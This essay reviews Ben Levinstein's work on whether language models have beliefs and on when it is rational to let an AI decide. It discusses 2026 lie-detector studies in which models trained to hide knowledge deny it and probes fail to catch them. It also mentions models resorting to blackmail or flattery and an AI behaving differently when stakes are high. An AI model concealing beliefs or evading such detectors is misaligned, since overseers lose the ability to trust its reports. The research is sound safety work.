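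The representation should also be coherent, meaning that it should roughly obey logic and the laws of probability. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise we can't say what the model thinks about the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Neither people nor models can be expected to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models and recommends treating formal coherence as a yardstick, which fits Herrmann and Levinstein's view.

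Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. A probe that reads beliefs about cities should also read beliefs about numbers or about a job applicant. Otherwise, researchers can't train it on settled questions and then trust it on open ones. They can test for uniformity by training a probe in one domain and trying it in another.

Finally, the model has to use the representation. Suppose it is raining, and a model recommends taking an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they read as false, the advice should get worse. If nothing changes, the probe has found something the model doesn't use. The test is harder in practice because nobody knows a model's overall aims, and an honest adviser and a deceiver would use the same true belief to do different things.

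Azaria and Mitchell had trained their probes for accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues had relied mainly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein hoped the criteria would work better together. They accepted that there might be nothing in a model that meets the criteria, and thought that in that case it would probably not be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

Other researchers have started to apply the criteria elsewhere. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion. The use criterion has the most support, because altering these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or flattery. The accuracy criterion has no direct counterpart for emotions, since it is unclear what would make an emotion correct.

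Uniformity is the least convincing of the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein called it a "pragmatic" requirement, which ensures that a representation is useful to the people studying the model. They granted that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. What counts as uniform also depends on the tools available, so a model could come to satisfy the criterion without changing. Poulis and colleagues found that probes can detect truth in early layers for simple facts but only in later layers for arithmetic, which counts against uniformity by the standard of simple probes. But a person who handled arithmetic and simple facts in different parts of her brain would still have beliefs about both. Uniformity seems to bear more on whether we can read a model's beliefs than on whether it has any.

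### What a model's behaviour can show

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought they could learn little from the models' behavior. Decision theorists usually infer a person's beliefs from her choices, for example by offering her bets or paying her according to a scoring rule. A language model can't collect the money and might not want it. In 2024, they also wrote that models did no long-term planning and simply output probabilities for the next token.

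That premise is weaker now that models work as agents that make plans, use tools and carry out long tasks, because there is far more behaviour to interpret. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire, such agents can have both. Levinstein had already conceded part of this with Goldstein. They wrote that a human being who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires, so text gives a model enough room to act.

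The best evidence that behaviour can reveal a model's beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they treated as the model's degree of belief and used to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

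Asking models directly also worked better than Levinstein and Herrmann had feared. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the four criteria as a reason not to base claims about belief on a single verbal report. Yet for Smolin and Wilder's best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's earlier suggestion that each session with a model might amount to a separate agent with its own beliefs.

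Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions, not the extended work of agents, and took no position on whether the models really have beliefs. They also gave the models no reason to mislead. When a model may be hiding something, its behaviour is the least trustworthy evidence, and the case for examining its internals is much stronger.

### Lie detectors in 2026

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were probes, one used a model's answers to unrelated questions, and one was a second model that read the first model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open-weight models to give false answers to trivia questions that they could otherwise answer correctly. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

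Then they trained 13 models to conceal something. One assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing her gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the shares of lies and of honest answers it correctly identified, so guessing would score 50%. An existing probe fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on these models, the method based on unrelated questions fell from 85% to 50%, and their own new probe fell from 81% to 65%. The model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

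That selection was hard to avoid, because researchers testing a lie detector need statements they know to be lies, and to know that they must already know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues concluded that detectors might still be useful as one tool among many, but that none could support a confident claim about a model's beliefs.

Role-play makes it less clear what a lie is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This choice is about safety as much as belief, since one could also say the character is sincere.

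Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes. Most did well when the false answers came from a character and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, but a probe could pass that test just by detecting the character's instructions. When both kinds of answer followed the same instructions, several probes did much worse. With Llama 3.3 70B, Cooney's new probe went from ranking a true answer above a false one 90% of the time to 33%. Many probes seemed to respond to things that usually accompany truth, such as whether an answer follows instructions or is one the model is likely to write.

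Von Klinski and colleagues regard this as concrete evidence for some of Levinstein and Herrmann's concerns. They also trained a new probe on examples where truth does not coincide with these other properties, and it reached 98% on the same test. This is encouraging, but they designed the training around the confusions they knew of, and they expect there are more.

A perfect lie detector would still miss deception that uses true statements. In a well-known American court case, a witness who had once had personal Swiss bank accounts was asked about them and replied that his company had had one, which was true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that a probe on a Llama model flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of misleading statements that were not false. Training the probe on short dialogues raised its detection rate for those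 misleading statements to 74%.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable to probes and reports that they can catch deception that the transcript doesn't reveal. In one of its tests, a model gives the same answer to a question ten times out of ten, then switches after a hint. The test counts the new answer as a falsehood the model doesn't believe. But Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in 2023 that a model can treat anything in its prompt as evidence, so the hint might instead have changed what the model believes.

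Levinstein spoke about the four criteria at the University of Maryland on February 6, 2026, before any of these tests appeared. In the abstract, on the university's *Ben Levinstein / Belief and trust in AI* (2026) page, he still held that current methods of interpreting models fail the criteria, for both conceptual and empirical reasons. He also planned to discuss how to deploy AI responsibly when it is uncertain whether a system has beliefs.

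## When does he think it is rational to let an AI decide?

Levinstein and his co-authors think it can be rational to let an AI decide when a person expects better results than from deciding for herself. People let doctors and financial advisers make decisions for them for the same reason, without sharing all their values or knowing exactly what they believe. The account grew out of Levinstein's earlier work on accuracy, in which he asked when a person should prefer someone else's credences to her own.

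### Accuracy as a guide to decisions

James Joyce's best-known argument shows how accuracy-first epistemologists hope to justify the laws of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Under the Brier score, her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.50 either way. Joyce argued that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is certain to be more accurate.

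The argument needs a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose we instead measure inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth, and someone is about to draw a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A credence of 1/3 in each colour gets a total penalty of 4/3 and a credence of 0 in each gets 1, so the absurd credences count as more accurate. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) rules out plain distance on practical grounds, by treating inaccuracy as the expected loss from acting on a credence across the decisions one might face.

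For any one decision, most differences in credence don't matter. If Alice takes an umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 2/5, she takes it whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.9. The difference matters only across many decisions with different thresholds.

She can evaluate another person's credences in the same way, by asking how much she would expect to lose if she kept her own preferences but used his credences to decide. The answer can depend on which decisions she expects to face. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 that her team won last night. Bob's credence will be either 0.25 or 0.75, while Carol has a 20% chance of knowing the result and otherwise has credence 0.5. Alice would adopt either person's credence on hearing it. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.1875 from Bob and 0.2 from Carol, so Bob is the better guide if she is equally likely to face a bet at any odds. Under the logarithmic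 score, which gives more weight to decisions that depend on near-certainty, the expected penalties are about 0.56 for Bob and 0.55 for Carol, so Carol is slightly better.

### Total trust

In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues worked out what a person must think of an expert to prefer using the expert's credences over their own for every decision. Their slogan was "deferring opinions is deferring decisions".

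On the traditional view, you defer to an expert by adopting her credence when you learn it. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. It fails when an expert is unsure whether hers is the expert opinion. If you suppose that it is, you should be certain of that, but copying all her credences would mean copying her doubt about it too.

Dorst and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, total trust. You totally trust an expert if, for any quantity and any threshold *t*, you expect the quantity to be at least *t* once you learn that she does. For instance, if you learn that she expects at least two inches of rain, you also expect at least two inches, but your estimate can differ from hers. They proved that you would let an expert who shares your values make every decision for you if and only if you totally trust her.

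One half of the proof, that total trust is necessary, is easy to follow. Suppose you don't totally trust her, so that if you learned she expected a share to pay at least $10, you would expect it to pay only $8. Now consider a choice between the share and a sure sum just under $10, close enough that her estimate can't fall between the two. She will take the share whenever she expects it to pay at least $10, and in those cases you expect it to pay only $8. You expect to do better by always taking the sure sum, so you would rather make this decision yourself. The other half, that total trust is enough, is harder to prove.

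The condition has to cover quantities, not just claims. Dorst had conjectured that a similar principle about the probabilities of claims would be enough. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, who developed the project's computational methods, found a counterexample. In it, you satisfy Dorst's principle but expect to lose money on a gamble that the expert is sure to accept. Dorst, Levinstein and Bernhard Salow proved the theorems and wrote the paper.

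You totally trust an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. This extends the 2017 idea from the decisions an agent expects to face to all possible decisions.

Hardly anyone deserves this much trust on every subject. *Local Trust*, one of a series of online posts that present the 2021 paper informally, applies the idea to a single topic. A forecaster has one of four credences in rain:

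| Her credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Without hearing from her, your credence in rain is 0.4. It rises to 0.75, as trust requires, if you learn that hers is *at least* 0.75, but only to 0.7 if you learn that hers is *exactly* 0.75. So you trust her about rain without adopting her exact credence, and you would rather let her bet on rain for you than bet without her help.

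Hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself would be better still. Suppose a ticket costs $0.72 and pays $1 if it rains. On your own, you would not buy it. She would buy it whenever her credence was at least 0.75, which would earn you an average of 0.4 × $0.03 = $0.012. If you heard her forecast first, you would buy only when she was certain, and earn an average of 1/15 × $0.28, or about $0.019. With an AI, too, you can often consult it and then decide for yourself. Delegation makes most sense when you have no time to consult it or couldn't make good use of its answer.

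### When values differ

The theorem about total trust assumes that the expert wants what you want. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* drops this assumption. Levinstein wrote it with Herrmann, who contributed equally, and with Abinav Chari, Isabelle Qian and Sree Sharvesh. They released it in December 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Levinstein's listed affiliations are Anthropic and Illinois, but according to the acknowledgements he did most of the research while on the Illinois faculty.

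Herrmann, Levinstein and their colleagues considered in turn an AI's beliefs, its values and its reach, meaning the range of decision problems and options available to it. The person who might delegate can be uncertain about all three. If she and the AI differ only in their beliefs, the 2021 theorem applies, and she should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if she totally trusts the AI.

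If the AI's values may also differ from hers, delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. Suppose she learned exactly what the AI believes and wants. If she would then prefer one act to another, the AI must prefer it too. If the AI considers one event more probable than another, she must then consider the first at least as probable as the second. The AI can start out with different opinions from hers, because these conditions concern what she would think after learning its beliefs and values.

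The condition is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to create a decision she would rather make herself. Suppose that if the AI turned out to have a certain state of mind, she would prefer act *a* and it would choose act *b*. She could then face a choice between two new acts that have the same results as *a* and *b* respectively if the AI has that state of mind, and the same results as each other if it doesn't. This choice matters only if the AI has that state of mind, and in that case the AI would choose the act she thinks is worse.

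The proof assumes that both parties are Bayesian agents who maximize expected utility, and that the set of acts is rich enough to include the new, composite ones. It also assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, so that it ignores what the composite acts would do if those were different. There are also technical conditions, such as one about how the AI breaks ties.

She can tolerate more disagreement with the AI if the range of decisions is narrower. Suppose she will face only a bet on rain, at a price she doesn't know yet, and her credence in rain is 0.5. The AI's credence is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks it is badly underconfident. She is certain that it will rain if the AI's credence is 0.6 and that it won't if the AI's credence is 0.4. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself. Yet if the AI's credence is 0.6 and a ticket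 that pays $1 if it rains costs $0.90, the AI will decline a bet that she would have taken had she known its credence.

Herrmann, Levinstein and their colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't consistently maximize expected utility. They argue that if broad delegation is this demanding with rational and transparent agents, it can only be harder with opaque ones. This is plausible but unproven, because their proof assumes that the AI chooses consistently between the original acts and the composite ones.

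They also suggest that the result helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even with capable systems. The result seems too weak to support this. It shows that there will be some decision a person would rather keep, but that decision could be an artificial one that never comes up, or one where the AI's error would do almost no harm. Whether to automate everything depends on how the AI would do on the decisions it is likely to face.

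An example in the paper shows how to weigh better information against worse values. A box holds a payoff for Alice of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gets the payoff if she opens the box and nothing if she leaves it shut. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it.

Bob can look inside another box first and learn one value that Alice's box doesn't contain. But his interests differ from hers. If he opens her box, the result is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her. Each is equally likely, and Alice doesn't know which.

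If the box is worth 4 more to Bob than to Alice, he always opens it, as she would, and she gets 2.00 on average. If it is worth 3 less to him, he opens it only when he has seen the −5 elsewhere. This protects Alice from every loss, but he also turns down the 3 and the 8 half the time, so her average falls to 11/6, or about 1.83. Overall, Alice expects 23/12, or about 1.92, from delegating and 2.00 from deciding for herself, so she should not delegate. If Bob shared her values, his extra information would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33.

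### When the AI faces different choices

So far, we have assumed that Alice and Bob would face the same problem. An AI may face different problems, because it has options that people lack or because its abilities lead it into new situations. The paper mentions sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiation. A perfectly aligned AI might therefore be a bad delegate because it would face worse problems, and a misaligned AI might be a good delegate because it would face more favorable ones.

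To compare Alice and Bob, Herrmann, Levinstein and their colleagues considered only gambles that one can accept or refuse. They scored each decider by its loss minus its gain, so a lower net score is better. The loss counts the losing gambles the decider accepts and the winning gambles it refuses, with the size of each payoff weighted by its probability. The gain counts the winning gambles it accepts. Alice should delegate if Bob's net score is no higher than hers.

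In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box if its average payoff is at least zero. Alice will get a random box from the first three below, and Bob will get a random box from all five. Each payoff in a box is equally likely.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Decision | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Open | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Open | 4.00 | 4.00 |
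| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | Refuse | 1.67 | 0 |
| 4 (Bob only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Open | 0 | 2.50 |
| 5 (Bob only) | 5, 5, 5 | Open | 0 | 5.00 |

Alice's average loss is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, for a net score of −0.11. Bob's figures are 1.53 and 3.10, for a net score of −1.57. Alice should delegate to Bob, although he is no wiser than she is. Even a delegate who tried to harm her could be worth having if he had enough reach that his worst option was better for her than her own best option.

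The verdict about the five boxes is right, but the net score is not a reliable way to reach it. Alice's expected payoff is the value of the winning gambles accepted, minus the losses from the losing gambles accepted. By the definitions above, the net score equals minus this expected payoff, plus the value of the winning gambles refused. Refusing a winning gamble already lowers the payoff, so the score in effect counts the missed win twice.

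This can reverse the decision. Suppose that if Alice decides for herself, she will face a sure payoff of 1 and take it. If she delegates, her delegate will face a payoff of either 4 or 6, with equal chance, and will take the 4 but refuse the 6. She expects 1 from deciding for herself and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from delegating, so she should delegate. But her net score is 0 − 1 = −1, and his is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. Under the rule, she would keep the decision, because the 6 he would refuse counts against him even though she would never have had the chance to take it.

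When both parties face the same gambles, the paper compares only their losses. This works because the total value of the available wins is the same for both, so a lower loss always means a higher expected payoff. The mistake arises only when the paper adds the gain to handle different gambles. Comparing expected payoffs directly easily fixes it. In the five-box example, these are 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob, so the highest fee she should pay him is the difference, 1.23. The gap between their net scores is 1.46, so she could overpay if she used that to set the fee.

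Comparing expected payoffs also has the advantage that it doesn't require reading an AI's beliefs, which Levinstein doubts anyone can do. In the abstract of his University of Maryland talk, he proposed to give conditions under which delegation is rational and ethical even when we are uncertain about an AI's internal states. He mentioned hiring and medical diagnosis as decisions that people increasingly hand over to AI. To estimate her expected payoff, Alice needs to know only which problems the AI would face and what it would do, so she could make the estimate even if the AI had no beliefs. The estimate doesn't settle whether delegating would be ethical, because it uses only her utilities and counts a rejected job applicant only as far as she cares about him.

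If the same kind of problem keeps coming up, Alice can learn these estimates by sometimes delegating and sometimes not. Herrmann, Levinstein and their colleagues found in preliminary simulations that a standard learning algorithm usually settled on the better policy. They cautioned that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. They also assumed that delegating is worth the same on average from one round to the next, which would not be true of an AI that behaved well in low-stakes trials and differently when the stakes were high.
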